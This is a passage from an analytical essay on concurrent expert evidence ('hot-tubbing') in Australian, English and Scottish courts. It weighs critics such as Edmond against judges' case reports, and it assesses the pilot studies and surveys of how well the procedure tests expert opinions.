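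Edmond's wider criticism is that judges idealised science. They spoke as if experts would become cooperative and impartial once lawyers stopped interfering. He compares this view with the four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942. Scientists were supposed to judge claims without regard to who made them, share their findings, put the truth before personal interests, and subject every claim to organised scepticism.

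Later research found that scientists often broke such norms. When Ian Mitroff studied scientists at NASA in the early 1970s, he found that they did so routinely. Some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and clung to favourite theories despite contrary evidence, and their colleagues did not necessarily think less of them for it. Edmond also points out that leading medical journals, which have technically competent staff, responded to commercial bias by requiring authors to disclose conflicts of interest and sponsors and to register clinical trials in advance, rather than by relying on more peer review.

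This undermines the claim that a discussion among experts will naturally be impartial, but it does not directly test whether experts are more careful when they testify beside a rival. Edmond's own interviews suggest a less idealistic reason why they might be. Several experts liked concurrent evidence because it let them hold incompetent opponents publicly to account. Such experts have a motive to expose a weak analysis even if they are no more impartial than anyone else.

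### Comparing the opinions or the witnesses

Downes favoured concurrent evidence partly because it kept more than one opinion before the judge. He quoted the adage "one story is true until another is told", which Sir Owen Dixon, a former Chief Justice of Australia, had relied on. A court that hears only one expert has no other expert opinion to test the evidence against. Downes's argument does not depend on the experts becoming impartial when they sit together, only on their opinions being sustainable and the judge being able to evaluate them.

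McClellan made the stronger claim that watching experts question each other greatly improved a judge's ability to decide which one to accept. Choosing between experts becomes harder as their number grows. According to the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, one Australian judge declined to use a hot tub for six competition experts because it would produce more argument than clarity. In the smartphone litigation between Apple and Samsung, another judge heard a much larger number of experts by dividing them into groups.

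Even with two experts, comparing their evidence may not show which one is right. Geoffrey Davies, a former appeal judge in Queensland, feared that trial judges would be left with opposing opinions from equally qualified experts, both fairly convincing and neither shaken by the discussion. The judge may then have to rely on how the experts behaved.

Edmond illustrates this with *Halverson v Dobler* (2006), a negligence case that McClellan himself decided. The main question was whether failing to perform an electrocardiogram was negligent and had caused a patient's catastrophic brain injuries. McClellan found the joint sessions highly productive. One of the general practitioners who testified impressed him by making reasonable concessions, and he noted that two others did not always do so. Edmond objects that concessions and clear answers do not establish whether an opinion is reliably founded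 or supported by the medical literature. They may reflect good judgement, but an experienced witness can also learn to concede a minor point.

Ergas and Davies both worried that the more confident expert would win. Ergas added that confidence has nothing to do with the quality of an analysis. Rares replied that these criticisms had not proved true in practice, and that he knew of no instances, even anecdotal ones. He admitted that people seldom want to explain in public why they performed badly, which makes the lack of complaints weak evidence. Later surveys asked participants about the problem.

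Rares's better reply was that witnesses make an impression on the judge under either procedure. A confident expert may do well in cross-examination too. Australia's highest court warned in *Fox v Percy* (2003) against relying too readily on a witness's appearance, because research had cast doubt on anyone's ability to detect falsehood that way. Rares thought concurrent evidence would give judges more substance to rely on instead. Still, a hesitant expert may look worse next to a fluent one than she would alone. Neither Rares nor his critics had compared the same experts under both procedures.

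### Edmond's case against reform without proof

The lack of such tests was central to Edmond's criticism. Before concurrent evidence had become routine, Edmond asked in *After Objectivity* (2003) whether objective expert evidence was possible or even desirable. Five years later, he said that nobody really knew how the reforms would work in practice, though he thought concurrent evidence had "a lot of potential" (*US courts favour move to the hot tub*, Lawyers Weekly, 2008).

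Edmond published two longer critiques, *Secrets of the 'Hot Tub'* (2008) and *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009). Rares responds to two points from the 2008 article. The first is that judges run hot tubs in idiosyncratic ways. Rares calls this a legitimate concern but replies that conventional cross-examination varies too, and that different disputes need different treatment. Edmond also recommends caution when experts tell a judge that they preferred the new procedure, because the judge has power over witnesses. Rares agrees that caution is appropriate but does not think this settles the matter.

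In the 2009 article, Edmond argues that the reforms mainly benefited the judges who promoted them. Judges gained more control over expert evidence, fewer issues to decide and shorter hearings, while some of the work moved to meetings and reports that the parties paid for. One expert said that the court's costs seemed to have fallen but his clients' costs had risen by 150%. This is one person's estimate, but it shows why shortening a hearing does not necessarily reduce the total cost of a case.

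Downes could partly answer this criticism. His tribunal had studied the use of concurrent evidence in nearly 50 cases, and he believed it was the only court or tribunal to have scientifically evaluated any way of giving evidence. The study collected statistics and the opinions of tribunal members, lawyers and experts. Participants can say whether they found the evidence easier to follow, but they do not usually know whether the tribunal's decision was correct.

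Edmond found it hard to deny that concurrent evidence could improve understanding, because experts can explain more fully in their own words and comment directly on each other's evidence, and the judge can question them more freely. But he saw no guarantee that it would narrow disagreement or make decisions more accurate, and little evidence that it reduced partisanship. He also questioned how serious partisanship was in most civil cases. If he was right, supporters of concurrent evidence had misjudged the problem it was meant to solve, though it could still be useful.

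### Rehearsed experts, advocates and cross-examination

Davies predicted that lawyers would audition experts for the hot tub and advise them on how to answer. Rares replied that lawyers could already do both under the traditional procedure, and that their professional rules against interfering with evidence still applied. This does not fully answer Edmond's related argument that lawyers have more reason to hire an expert who will not make damaging concessions if they cannot attend the experts' meeting or control the first part of the session. Experienced litigation specialists fit that description better than newcomers. A reform meant to weaken lawyers' influence could therefore increase demand for the professional witnesses Woolf had criticised.

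An expert who questions an opponent may also start to behave like a lawyer. Davies called the hot tub "too adversarial". Edmond describes a large dispute over the rights to televise Australian football in which the judge made limited use of concurrent evidence, and one expert still tended to argue the case for the telecommunications company Telstra. Courts continue to worry about this whether or not they use hot tubs. *Advocate Economists and the Competition Appeal Tribunal* (Mosby, 2026) reports a recent warning from the British tribunal's president that economists who ignore obvious points against their client defeat their own purpose and do not help the tribunal.

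Finally, a joint session can weaken cross-examination without formally restricting it. Edmond observed that barristers were not always sure how vigorously they could question experts in what was supposed to be a less adversarial setting. One told him that he would cross-examine regardless of what the judge thought. Edmond thought concurrent evidence should improve understanding, but only if vigorous cross-examination was kept.

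Questioning the valuers together might stop a lawyer from exposing a flaw step by step. Suppose the lawyer has discovered that A used a rate of 12.5% for a similar building last year, when a low valuation suited A's client. B may not know about that report. The lawyer first wants A to agree that the buildings are similar, then that the market has not changed, and only then to explain the different rate. If B interrupts after the first question to discuss interest rates, A has time to anticipate the last one. Judges can prevent this by letting lawyers question an expert alone, as Rares sometimes did in *Strong Wise v Esso* (2010), a case with eight experts from five fields.

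## What judges report from particular cases

Much of the support for concurrent evidence comes from judgments in which the judge describes using it. These descriptions are usually short and mostly concern how quickly or clearly the experts testified. It is harder to find a judge who identifies a mistake in an expert's reasoning and explains how the joint session revealed it.

### How much time judges think they saved

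*Re Baby X* (2011) was a dispute in the English family courts about the care of a disabled child. With all parties' agreement, Mr Justice Ryder heard three experts together. He took one topic at a time, asked each expert the same questions, and encouraged them to add to or explain one another's answers. The lawyers could cross-examine after each topic. Ryder wrote, in a passage quoted by the Civil Justice Council, that one might have expected the experts to take two days, but they finished within four hours.

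Estimates from other cases are similar. In *Halverson v Dobler*, the Australian negligence case about the missing electrocardiogram, five doctors testified together for a day and a half. By one estimate, hearing them one at a time would have taken at least six days. An English judge told Jackson about a 15-day construction trial in which one pair of experts testified together on building surveying and another pair on the sums of money in dispute. Each pair took two days, and the judge thought separate testimony might have taken at least twice as long.

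| Case | Experts heard together | Time taken | Estimate for sequential evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Re Baby X* (2011) | Three | 4 hours | 2 days |
| *Halverson v Dobler* (2006) | Five | 1.5 days | At least 6 days |
| English construction trial (reported in 2016) | Two pairs, heard separately | 2 days for each pair | At least 4 days for each pair |

The last column is guesswork because nobody also heard the same experts give evidence sequentially, though judges have plenty of practice at predicting how long witnesses will take. They are probably right that the joint sessions were shorter, but by how much is uncertain. In *Re Baby X*, for example, the agenda came partly from discussions among the experts, which might have shortened sequential evidence too.

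In *Streetmap v Google* (2016), an English competition case, Mr Justice Roth wrote that hearing the two sides' economists together had considerably shortened their evidence. The whole trial was also much shorter than expected, but he attributed that to Streetmap dropping many of its allegations and to cooperation between the parties. Comparing the trial's planned and actual lengths would therefore overstate the time saved by the hot tub.

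Roth added that the process had required considerable preparation by the court. Jackson does not see this as a real drawback, because the judge must master the expert evidence anyway, and doing so early makes the judgment easier to write. This is a good argument for cases that end in a judgment, but if the parties settle just before the experts testify, the judge has done the extra reading for nothing.

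### What happened to the disagreements

In *Harrison v Shepherd Homes* (2011), the lawyers first cross-examined the engineering experts in the usual way. Mr Justice Ramsey then heard the engineers together about ten individual properties. He wrote that this highlighted how far they agreed and left him with limited differences to decide. His wording suggests that the joint session revealed existing agreement more than it changed anyone's mind.

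A judge of the Chancery Division, which handles much of England's property and business litigation, told Jackson about two cases in which the judge thought the procedure had saved time and focused the evidence. In one, the parties disagreed about whether some 50 items of heavy equipment were fixtures, meaning legally part of the building. The other was a three-sided dispute about building defects and the cost of repairing them.

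All three cases involved a long list of similar items. If two experts can agree on how to assess the first item, they can often assess the rest the same way and discuss only the exceptions. Under sequential evidence, each would go through the whole list alone, and the judge would have to match up their answers afterwards. A joint session should therefore be efficient, but it doesn't protect against a mistake both experts make in their approach, which would affect every item.

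The *Streetmap* case shows more fully how a dispute can narrow. Streetmap ran an online map service. In 2007, Google began showing a clickable Google Maps image at or near the top of some search results, with the link to Streetmap further down. Streetmap argued that this abused Google's dominance in online search. The court assumed for the purposes of the trial that Google was dominant, so the question was whether its conduct was an abuse.

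Craig Lonie, Streetmap's economist, and Patrick Smith, Google's, agreed that harm to competition would require a dominant firm to use its market power to limit rivals' access to customers or to something else they needed, so that the rivals suffered for reasons other than the merits of their products. They also agreed that this was not really a case of "bundling", where a firm ties one product to another, although Streetmap had described it that way in its formal claim. Roth treated the complaint as one of discrimination, because Google gave its own map a prominent position that it denied to others.

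The economists also considered a hypothetical supermarket that dominates grocery retailing and reserves the best shelves for its own brands of tea and biscuits. Smith accepted that this could be anti-competitive, but only if shelf position was an important way of attracting customers. Roth thought this qualification was fair. The disagreement had moved from a question of principle to a question of fact, which in Streetmap's case was how much the map's position mattered.

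The economists remained very divided after the hot tub over what some of the data meant. Much of their reports consisted of different measurements of searches for online maps. Roth observed that the fundamental economic issues were not particularly complex. The experts had therefore agreed on the easier part and left him to decide the harder part. They may have reached some of that agreement before the session, since they had already exchanged reports.

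*Fluor v ZPMC*, the wind-farm case with the hybrid order, later involved a dispute about how to measure delay. RPC's *Retrospective and prospective delay analyses* (2018) explains that the court considered two approaches and whether they lead to the same results. A prospective analysis estimates the delay a problem is likely to cause, while a retrospective one measures the delay that actually occurred. Two experts who use different approaches may be answering different questions, as the risk experts were in *Cassimatis*. A joint session is a good way to reveal this, but the judge must still decide which question matters under the contract.

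### Whether the session exposed a weak opinion

Roth had no doubt about the two economists' expertise, but he found that even in their shared session, each tended to become an advocate for the side that had hired him. Heerey and Downes expected experts to become less partisan when they sat beside a colleague. The economists might have been more partisan if they had testified separately.

Other experts in the same trial did not take part in the hot tub. Streetmap had asked one of them, the computer science professor Wolfgang Emmerich, how Google could have displayed maps from other companies. Jack Menzel, a Google director who had worked on the maps feature, criticised Emmerich's proposals in written statements, and Emmerich replied in further reports. Under cross-examination, Emmerich accepted that he had overplayed some of his replies.

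This is a clear example of an expert retreating from an overstatement without concurrent evidence. It required someone who knew the technology well enough to find the problem, time for him to write out his criticisms, and a lawyer to press the point in court. Edmond had argued that sequential evidence can use an opponent's knowledge in much the same way.

Cross-examination was not always so effective. Gary Gale, Google's expert on digital maps, refused to accept that users could gain anything from a choice of two maps, and Roth found him somewhat adversarial on the point. The experts also addressed different subjects, so one cannot use the trial to rank the two procedures.

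In *Visy Packaging v Siegwerk* (2013), a Federal Court of Australia case, Justice Gray was much more enthusiastic. He called the process "a great deal more satisfactory" than the traditional method, according to KordaMentha, a firm whose forensic accountants testify in hot tubs. The experts took the issues in their joint report in order and debated them with few interruptions. They then made final statements, after which the lawyers asked questions about the substance of the dispute. Gray thought this saved time and money.

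He also welcomed the absence of tactical questions meant to discredit either witness. This was an improvement if the lawyers would otherwise have asked questions irrelevant to the experts' opinions, such as one about the coefficient of expansion of brass. But some questions that damage an expert's reputation, such as one about the rate a valuer used the year before, are also good tests of the opinion. The lack of such questions in *Visy* could mean that the experts had no weaknesses of this kind or that nobody looked for them.

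Judges can be much more specific about a failed analysis. Justice Pepper's Land and Environment Court of New South Wales paper discusses *Dasreef v Hawchar* (2011), a case about the admissibility of evidence. A worker claimed that he had been exposed to silica dust, and an expert, Dr Basden, gave evidence about the amount. Australia's highest court found no basis for treating Dr Basden's figure as expert opinion. He had not measured the dust or calculated its level, and nothing in his evidence showed that his training allowed him to offer more than a "ballpark figure".

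A reader can check that reasoning because it identifies the claim and the missing steps. Ryder, Ramsey and Gray praised their joint sessions in more general terms. To show that a hot tub had exposed a weak analysis, a judge would need to give similar details and say which question revealed the problem and who asked it.

### Seven experts in a jury box

*SSE v Hochtief* was the first case in which Scotland's Court of Session used concurrent evidence. In 2009, part of a water tunnel collapsed at the Glendoe hydroelectric scheme near Loch Ness, a few months after the scheme started operating. SSE, the energy company, sued Hochtief, the contractor that designed and built the scheme, for about £130 million. Doran (2017) reports in *All in together* that the court sat for 91 days and heard from 19 experts and 46 other witnesses.

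Lord Woolman followed a procedure close to the English one. Scottish Legal News' *Light at the end of the tunnel in 'hot tubbing' case?* describes three sessions, one of which lasted two days and involved seven experts. They sat in the jury box and shared one microphone.

Woolman called this "an extremely valuable exercise". He said he would otherwise have heard complex testimony weeks apart, but could instead hear the opinions together, and the experts could challenge one another. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Design liability under the NEC form of contract* reports that he also said the experts gave crisp answers. Part of the benefit therefore came from closing a long gap between the experts' testimony, which had also troubled Australian judges. Doran notes that the sessions supplemented cross-examination, so Woolman's praise does not support replacing it.

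He liked the procedure, but found it most useful for narrow technical disputes and less useful when the experts had little common ground or the subject was too detailed. It is likely to be less useful, then, for a flaw in a long calculation or a disagreement about a whole method.

The tunnel had collapsed because Hochtief had not installed enough rock bolts and sprayed concrete to support it where it passed through poor rock. SSE argued that Hochtief had misclassified the rock. After hearing the tunnelling experts, Woolman held that Hochtief had used reasonable skill and care and that the collapse was not due to a defect that existed when SSE took over the scheme, as Scottish Legal News' *Energy company's £130m claim against contractor over hydroelectric scheme tunnel collapse dismissed* reports. SSE therefore had to bear most of the loss, though Woolman awarded it £1 million for the time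 the scheme was out of operation.

In 2018, an appeal court reversed the main result by two votes to one. According to Scottish Construction Now's *SSE wins £130m damages claim against contractor over hydroelectric scheme tunnel collapse*, the appeal concerned whether there was a defect at takeover and whether Hochtief, the contractor, could rely on having used reasonable skill. The Law Society of Scotland's *SSE wins appeal over £107m tunnel collapse claim* (2018) explains that the majority held that the contract placed the risk of the collapse on Hochtief. Hochtief had to pay most of the cost of a second tunnel.

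The appeal appears to have been decided on how the contract applied to the collapse, not on a mistake in the tunnelling evidence, so this reversal does not show that the hot tub failed. It also does not show that Woolman understood that evidence correctly. A judge can get the geology right and the contract wrong, or the other way round, so the final result of a case is a poor measure of how well the experts' session worked.

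### The Kilmore East bushfire trial

The largest test took place in Australia. On Black Saturday in February 2009, a fire that started at a power line near Kilmore East in Victoria killed 119 people. Almost 6,000 claimants sought more than A$1 billion from the electricity distributor, the company that managed the line and the state government. The trial, before Justice Jack Forrest, lasted 208 days and involved 40 experts in subjects such as metallurgy and the spread of fire. The court held six concurrent evidence sessions, the largest with nine experts.

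Forrest ordered 14 pre-trial meetings of experts, which Victorian courts call conclaves. According to MTECC's *Matthews v SPI Electricity Pty Ltd*, a barristers' case note, he did not assume experts who met together should testify together. After reading the joint reports, he might bring experts from several conclaves into one session. Mixing fields would be close to what the STEPS Centre suggested for exposing shared assumptions. Forrest also emphasised that "This is not a trial by expert" and that he would decide the issues on all the evidence.

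Forrest had help that few judges receive. An associate justice moderated the larger conclaves, and two technical assessors advised Forrest on the most complicated evidence and helped question the experts. *Black Saturday* (McKenzie, 2016) found that participants thought these measures had helped the parties and the court understand the evidence. The court supported McKenzie's research, and he conducted the interviews after the case was over. If the sessions worked well, the assessors may have contributed as much as the decision to seat the experts together.

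Some participants also complained that it was unclear how the lawyers had briefed the experts. Others were concerned that the experts led investigations without lawyers, who might have asked whether the extra knowledge was worth the cost. McKenzie attributes part of the tension to the different aims of science and litigation. The experts wanted a more complete explanation of the fire, while the court needed only enough evidence to decide, on the balance of probability, who was responsible. In a companion paper on the preparations for trial, McKenzie (2016) found that the court had not intervened much in managing the experts beforehand, despite the volume and complexity of their evidence.

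The parties settled after the trial but before judgment, so nobody knows how Forrest would have used what he heard. Another judge of the Supreme Court of Victoria approved the settlement in *Matthews v AusNet Electricity Services Pty Ltd & Ors* (2014), and the defendants paid about A$494 million. The court therefore published no findings on which experts were right or whether a joint session had exposed an error. The trial showed that a court could hear nine experts at once, but not whether doing so would have led to a better decision.

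Jim Delany, a Victorian barrister who supplied the Civil Justice Council with material on the case, gave a 2016 conference paper subtitled "Approach with Caution", which Jackson summarises in his lecture. Delany mainly objected that advocates lose control over how an important part of their case is presented. Yet he accepted that a hot tub could be very effective if everyone did their job properly, that it could help a judge with complex scientific issues, and that it "without doubt" saved hearing time. These concessions carry some weight because they come from a critic, though Jackson was a supporter and chose which ones to mention.

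### When the arrangements go wrong

Smaller cases can also have practical problems. In the native title case of the Ngadju, an Aboriginal people in Western Australia, anthropologists testified together in 2012 about the group's traditional rights to land. The Federal Court had no detailed protocol at the time, so it sent the experts a paper by Rares explaining the process. The courtroom was poorly equipped for the session, which distracted them.

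Davitt, in *Expert Matters*, describes a more serious problem in an Australian trial, where both sides objected to the admissibility of the experts' evidence just as 12 experts were about to enter the hot tub. An agenda drawn from joint statements depends on the court admitting the opinions in them. If the judge excludes some, the remaining experts may have no one left to answer, and the parties may have paid for meetings about evidence that the court will never consider.

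### How often courts use it, and which cases are missing

KordaMentha gives the most specific count, saying that more than 70 Australian cases used concurrent evidence in 2012. John Temple-Cole and Samantha Farthing of the same firm had also written in the legal journal Hearsay that upwards of 70 cases had used it "in the past year". They offered readers a list on request but did not explain how they had compiled it. Calculating a rate would also require the number of cases that involved opposing experts. In a count of cases, a short session with two valuers is one use, as are the six sessions in the bushfire trial together.

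Temple-Cole and Farthing's article also shows how much those uses could vary. Six of the firm's partners had taken part in ten hot tubs across seven jurisdictions. The sessions were generally shorter than traditional cross-examination, and the judge usually asked questions. Some sessions had no joint report, and even with one, lawyers did not always question the experts on it at length. In one case, the questions concerned only what an expert had said in his opening statement. None of the ten sessions included closing statements.

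In Britain, *Hot Tubs and Expert Witnesses* (Moir and McDonough, 2016) treated hot tubs as part of the Competition Appeal Tribunal's developing practice within a year of the *Streetmap* judgment. The article indicates that their use was spreading among specialists, but it does not count how often they were used.

Edmond, Ferguson and Ward (2018), in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, reviewed what was known about the procedure in the United Kingdom, drawing partly on published judgments. They concluded that the evidence for its effectiveness was "largely anecdotal and impressionistic". Much of it came from specialist courts and tribunals, where the decision-makers already knew something about the experts' field. They accepted that the procedure can work well when handled skilfully, but questioned whether enough was known to justify extending the judge-led form widely in the general civil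 courts.

The English cases fit that description. Roth was president of the Competition Appeal Tribunal when he heard *Streetmap* in the High Court, and Ramsey heard *Harrison* in the Technology and Construction Court. The circuit judge who told Jackson that he usually used hot-tubbing also heard mainly construction cases. He said that in disputes about party walls and tree-root damage, many of the experts knew one another and the judge. He had also had good results with experts who were strangers to him and to each other, which suggests that the participants don't need to know one another, although he still knew the subject in those cases.

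Published judgments can provide examples of errors that hot-tubbing exposed, but even a large sample cannot show how many went unnoticed. If an expert makes a mistake that neither the opposing expert nor the judge notices, the judgment will not mention it, and the judge may even praise the session for its clarity.

Judges also keep some unpromising cases out of the process, much as the English criteria recommend. In *Boardman* (2001), the Supreme Court of New South Wales did not send four medical experts to a joint conference because they clearly and firmly disagreed on the central issues. In *Spasovic* (2002), the same court saw no reasonable expectation that a conference would produce agreement on any issue. The judge who thought six competition experts too many for a hot tub was hearing the C7 case, which Thomson Reuters describes as one of the largest in the Federal Court's history. These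 decisions may all have been sensible, but they probably mean that judges' praise for hot-tubbing comes from easier cases.

David Locke wrote in the New Law Journal (2016) that his recent experience of a trial had made him question the effectiveness of concurrent evidence. But a judge who has ordered a hot tub has little reason to write in the judgment that it was a mistake, particularly if the losing side is considering an appeal.

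Lawyers who write about their own cases have interests too. Doran's firm acted for Hochtief, and her favourable article on the Scottish hot tub appeared in May 2017, after Hochtief won at trial and before it lost on appeal. Nothing suggests that she misdescribed the sessions, but a lawyer for the side that lost at trial might have remembered them differently.

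## What pilots and surveys found

A judgment gives only the judge's opinion of a session. Four studies gathered other participants' opinions as well, or covered many cases at once. Two followed cases through an Australian tribunal and the Manchester courts. The other two were based on the recollections of people in England and Western Australia.

### Routine medical claims in an Australian tribunal

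The Administrative Appeals Tribunal knew of no empirical research on whether concurrent evidence worked, so it ran its own study. According to *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal* (Downes, 2004), the Tribunal wanted data from at least 50 hearings. It collected data only from New South Wales cases in which both sides had representatives. The early cases were all claims by injured workers or military veterans, and the experts were all doctors, most often orthopaedic surgeons and psychiatrists.

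Tribunal members picked the cases. They considered whether the outcome depended on the expert evidence, and whether the experts were addressing the same issues and had similar specialities and levels of expertise. If the facts were in dispute, the members also considered whether the doctors could comment on several versions of the facts. The parties could object, but the tribunal made the final decision.

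In this fairly free form of hot-tubbing, the doctors were supposed to arrive early enough to confer before giving evidence. Each then summarised their opinion. The respondent's doctor questioned the applicant's doctor without lawyers intervening, and then they swapped roles. After both doctors had given a closing summary, the lawyers could ask any remaining questions.

By the end of January 2004, members had rejected 45 cases as unsuitable and had used the procedure in about 30 hearings. They had chosen at least 37 other cases for it, but those ended without a joint session, mostly because the parties settled. Only about a quarter of these 112 cases therefore produced a session that anyone could rate.

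Downes had the members' reasons for 32 of the rejections. The most common, given ten times, was that the experts had different levels of expertise. Six times, members expected concurrent evidence to increase costs too much, and five times they expected it to lengthen the hearing. These exclusions affect the findings about time, because the study left out the cases that members expected to run longer with concurrent evidence.

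Downes reported 26 responses from members who had held a joint session. Eighteen were very satisfied, eight were satisfied and none was dissatisfied. They also answered more specific questions:

| What members rated | Responses, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Comparing the experts' evidence | 24 found it easier |
| Making the decision | 24 thought the procedure enhanced it |
| Objectivity of the evidence | 21 thought it improved |
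| Quality of the evidence | 19 thought it improved |
| Writing and delivering the decision | 17 found it easier, 11 faster |
| Time the experts took | 10 less, 14 about the same, 2 more |
| Length of the hearing | 8 shorter, 17 the same, 1 longer |

Almost all the members found the experts easier to compare, but most saw no change in the length of the hearing. When the experts took less time, they saved at most about two hours. In one of the two cases where they took longer, the lawyers had apparently used traditional questioning to go over what the doctors had already covered.

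Savings in big cases can be much larger. The same tribunal heard the Coonawarra wine dispute in five weeks, when the parties had expected it to take six months. But that case had many parties and experts. If two doctors would have needed only a few hours between them, there is little time to save.

All the members agreed that one benefit was that the doctors could give their opinions on the facts as they had emerged at the hearing, instead of relying on notes from a consultation months earlier. If a worker's account of an injury had changed in the meantime, both doctors could respond to the new version.

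The result on objectivity is harder to interpret because some members had chosen cases for the procedure expecting it to make the evidence more objective. Members then rated whether it had, and people who expect an improvement are more likely to notice one. The study also had no group of similar cases heard sequentially, so members were comparing each session with what they imagined would otherwise have happened. Downes himself described these early results as "of limited statistical importance".

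The tribunal finished the study in November 2005. By then it had considered close to 200 cases and used concurrent evidence in almost 50, again about a quarter. All but one were medical claims. In a speech to a veterans' law conference, published by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006), Downes said the data suggested that concurrent evidence significantly benefited decision-making and did not lengthen most hearings. Members, representatives and experts were generally satisfied, though participants had raised concerns, which the tribunal planned to address in guidelines.

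"No adverse effect" is a much weaker claim than the usual one that concurrent evidence saves time, and it fits the early figures. Downes gave no final statistics in that speech. A few months earlier, in another speech published by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006), he told barristers that reciting them "would not be a good idea", and said only that the procedure was generally effective and that people, "even" lawyers, broadly liked it.

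Some of the tribunal's members are doctors, which limits how far these results apply elsewhere. Downes thought the doctors improved decisions in suitable compensation cases. When two surgeons disagree, a member with medical training can follow more of the argument than a judge who has only studied law.

### Three trials in Manchester

The English pilot was meant to show whether the Australian procedure would work in ordinary courts. Judge Waksman's list of cases includes one in which a judge ordered concurrent evidence and then revoked the order, because the disputes over handwriting and computing both involved serious challenges to the experts' credibility.

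The pilot began in June 2010, but only three of its cases had reached trial by the end of 2011. In *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot*, Genn (2012) analysed 16 questionnaires from the three judges, five barristers, five solicitors and three experts. The participants sent their answers to University College London, where Genn worked, and neither the court nor the other parties saw them. Experts could therefore criticise the procedure without offending the judge, which removed some of the pressure that worried Edmond.

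The first trial was about whether some vehicles were fit for purpose, and each side had an engineer. The second was about cargo damaged in transit, and the experts disagreed about whether a harmful substance was present. In the third, two surveyors differed by about 10 centimetres on where a boundary lay.

Nearly everyone found the evidence easier to compare and more efficiently presented. In the cargo case, the judge most valued the chance to check that he understood the experts' technical methods, including their limitations and the conclusions they could support. That understanding can help expose weak analysis, because a judge who knows a test's limits is less likely to accept an exaggerated claim about its result. But he did not report that the session had revealed such a claim, and he thought the procedure best suited to fairly narrow issues.

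The engineer who replied had been giving evidence for 43 years. In a conventional trial, he had to explain his disagreement to his own side's barrister, who sometimes needed several attempts to understand it before putting it to the other expert. In the joint session he could tell the judge directly, but he saw no particular difference in how easy the process was overall.

The questionnaire also asked whether the process had subjected the evidence to more rigorous or less rigorous testing. This is the closest any of the four studies came to asking about the exposure of weak analysis, and here the answers differed by profession:

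| Trial | Judge | Barristers | Solicitors | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | More rigorous | Both less rigorous | One more, one less | No view reported |
| Damaged cargo | Little difference | Less rigorous | No separate view reported | One more, one no difference |
| Boundary | More rigorous | The one who replied: less rigorous | The one who replied: no improvement | Neither replied |

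No judge thought the testing had become less rigorous, and no barrister thought it had become more rigorous. Barristers might be expected to miss cross-examination because they have a professional interest in it, but they also know which questions they didn't get to ask. A judge who hears ten of a barrister's 30 prepared questions can't know what the other 20 were, so the discussion may seem thorough.

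The barristers were also rating a version of the procedure that discouraged full cross-examination, as did the 2013 rule based on it. One barrister in the cargo case complained that the session was hard to prepare for and that it was unclear what should happen after the judge's questions. The current English rule gives lawyers more room to question experts and might have been rated higher for rigour, but the pilot did not test it.

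Opinions also differed on whether the process encouraged objectivity. In the vehicles case, the lawyers generally thought it had. The judges in the cargo and boundary cases saw no obvious effect, and the boundary judge noted that both surveyors were very experienced. Nobody thought the procedure had made the experts less objective.

Participants disagreed about cost even when they agreed that the trial had been shorter. One estimated a saving of £7,000 to £10,000, while another thought that costs had definitely increased. Two solicitors explained that a shorter session might save nothing because experts charge by the day, even if they finish at lunchtime. The judge in the boundary case thought that the court had saved about half the time, but that the parties had already incurred their costs by then.

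Genn described the evidence as "admittedly slim" and wanted many more cases before drawing firm conclusions, but she recommended adding concurrent evidence to the English rules as an option. This was partly because participants on both winning and losing sides had liked it. The claimants' lawyers in the boundary case, for example, reported positively on it after losing. This was a reasonable basis for letting judges try it, though three trials could not show which cases it suits. Locke (2016) observed in *Time to empty the tub?* that English judges and lawyers still had relatively modest experience of the procedure in civil trials.

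### The cases that settled

About 15 other Manchester cases had entered the pilot but did not produce a trial that Genn could study. Most had settled, and a few were still waiting to be heard. The disputes included ones over share prices, pensions, building defects and wine-packing machinery.

Some members of the Australian tribunal believed that the prospect of a hot tub encouraged settlement. One wrote that a case had settled the day before the hearing because the doctors were due to testify together and their opinions were already close. The member thought the parties would otherwise probably have settled on the day of the hearing, at greater expense.

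But close opinions also make a case easier to settle under any procedure, and members preferred cases in which the experts were addressing the same issues. Most litigation ends before a hearing anyway. A researcher would need to compare settlement rates in similar cases with and without an order for concurrent evidence to find out whether it makes a difference. The tribunal's 45 rejected cases would not be a fair comparison because the members rejected them for being different. Genn planned to investigate the settled Manchester cases in a final report.

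### A wider survey in England

The Civil Justice Council tried to reach more people in 2016 with separate online surveys for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses. An online legal publisher advertised them, and Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for injured patients, sent the experts' survey to people on its database. Fourteen judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts replied. They had chosen to take part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Medical experts may be overrepresented too.

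The percentages can mislead because not everyone answered every question. Five of the six judges who answered the question about quality (83%) thought that the procedure had improved the evidence. Even if those six had been a random sample of English judges, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to more than 99%, so the result is compatible with most judges disagreeing.

The lawyers were a larger group, but 21 of them drew on experience of arbitration and only four on experience of the English courts. Their answers therefore provide little evidence of how a generalist judge handles hot-tubbing.

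The survey responses show how much the procedure varied. Of the 32 lawyers who answered, 18 said that the experts had been allowed to question each other. The other 14 cases lacked this questioning, which supposedly makes it hard for an expert to hide a mistake. Full cross-examination often took place as well, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the joint session.

The judges' responses also partly overlap with those in Jackson's lecture, because he passed the Council the replies to an informal survey he had sent judges in May 2016. A story about a successful hot tub that appears in both should be counted only once.

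### Experts in Western Australia

The State Administrative Tribunal in Western Australia, which reviews planning decisions among other things, has used both experts' meetings and joint sessions for years. An article in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, describes research on how experts who had appeared there over a ten-year period viewed the two procedures. The research started from the premise that much had been written about the theory but little was known about what experts thought.

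The findings strongly supported claims that the procedures save time and costs and help to identify the real issues. Experts are well placed to judge this because they know how long they spent preparing and can tell whether the hearing dealt with the point on which they disagreed. They are less able to judge whether the tribunal chose the right opinion, since each already believes his or her own was right.

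The tribunal's decisions give some idea of what the experts were describing. In *Ironbridge Holdings* (2007), which Edmond quotes, the joint session on traffic engineering took less than a day, though it had been estimated to take a week or more. The tribunal praised the experts for helping it grasp complex issues quickly, but significant professional disagreement remained. An expert could truthfully report that such a session saved time and identified the real issues, even though it resolved few of them.

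### Where the professions agree and differ

Judges, lawyers and experts mostly agree that hearing the experts together makes their opinions easier to compare. This is the best-supported finding in the four studies. Participants reported it in small medical claims and commercial trials, in two countries, and some did so even though they saw no other benefit. The finding is unsurprising, since the experts answer the same question within minutes of each other.

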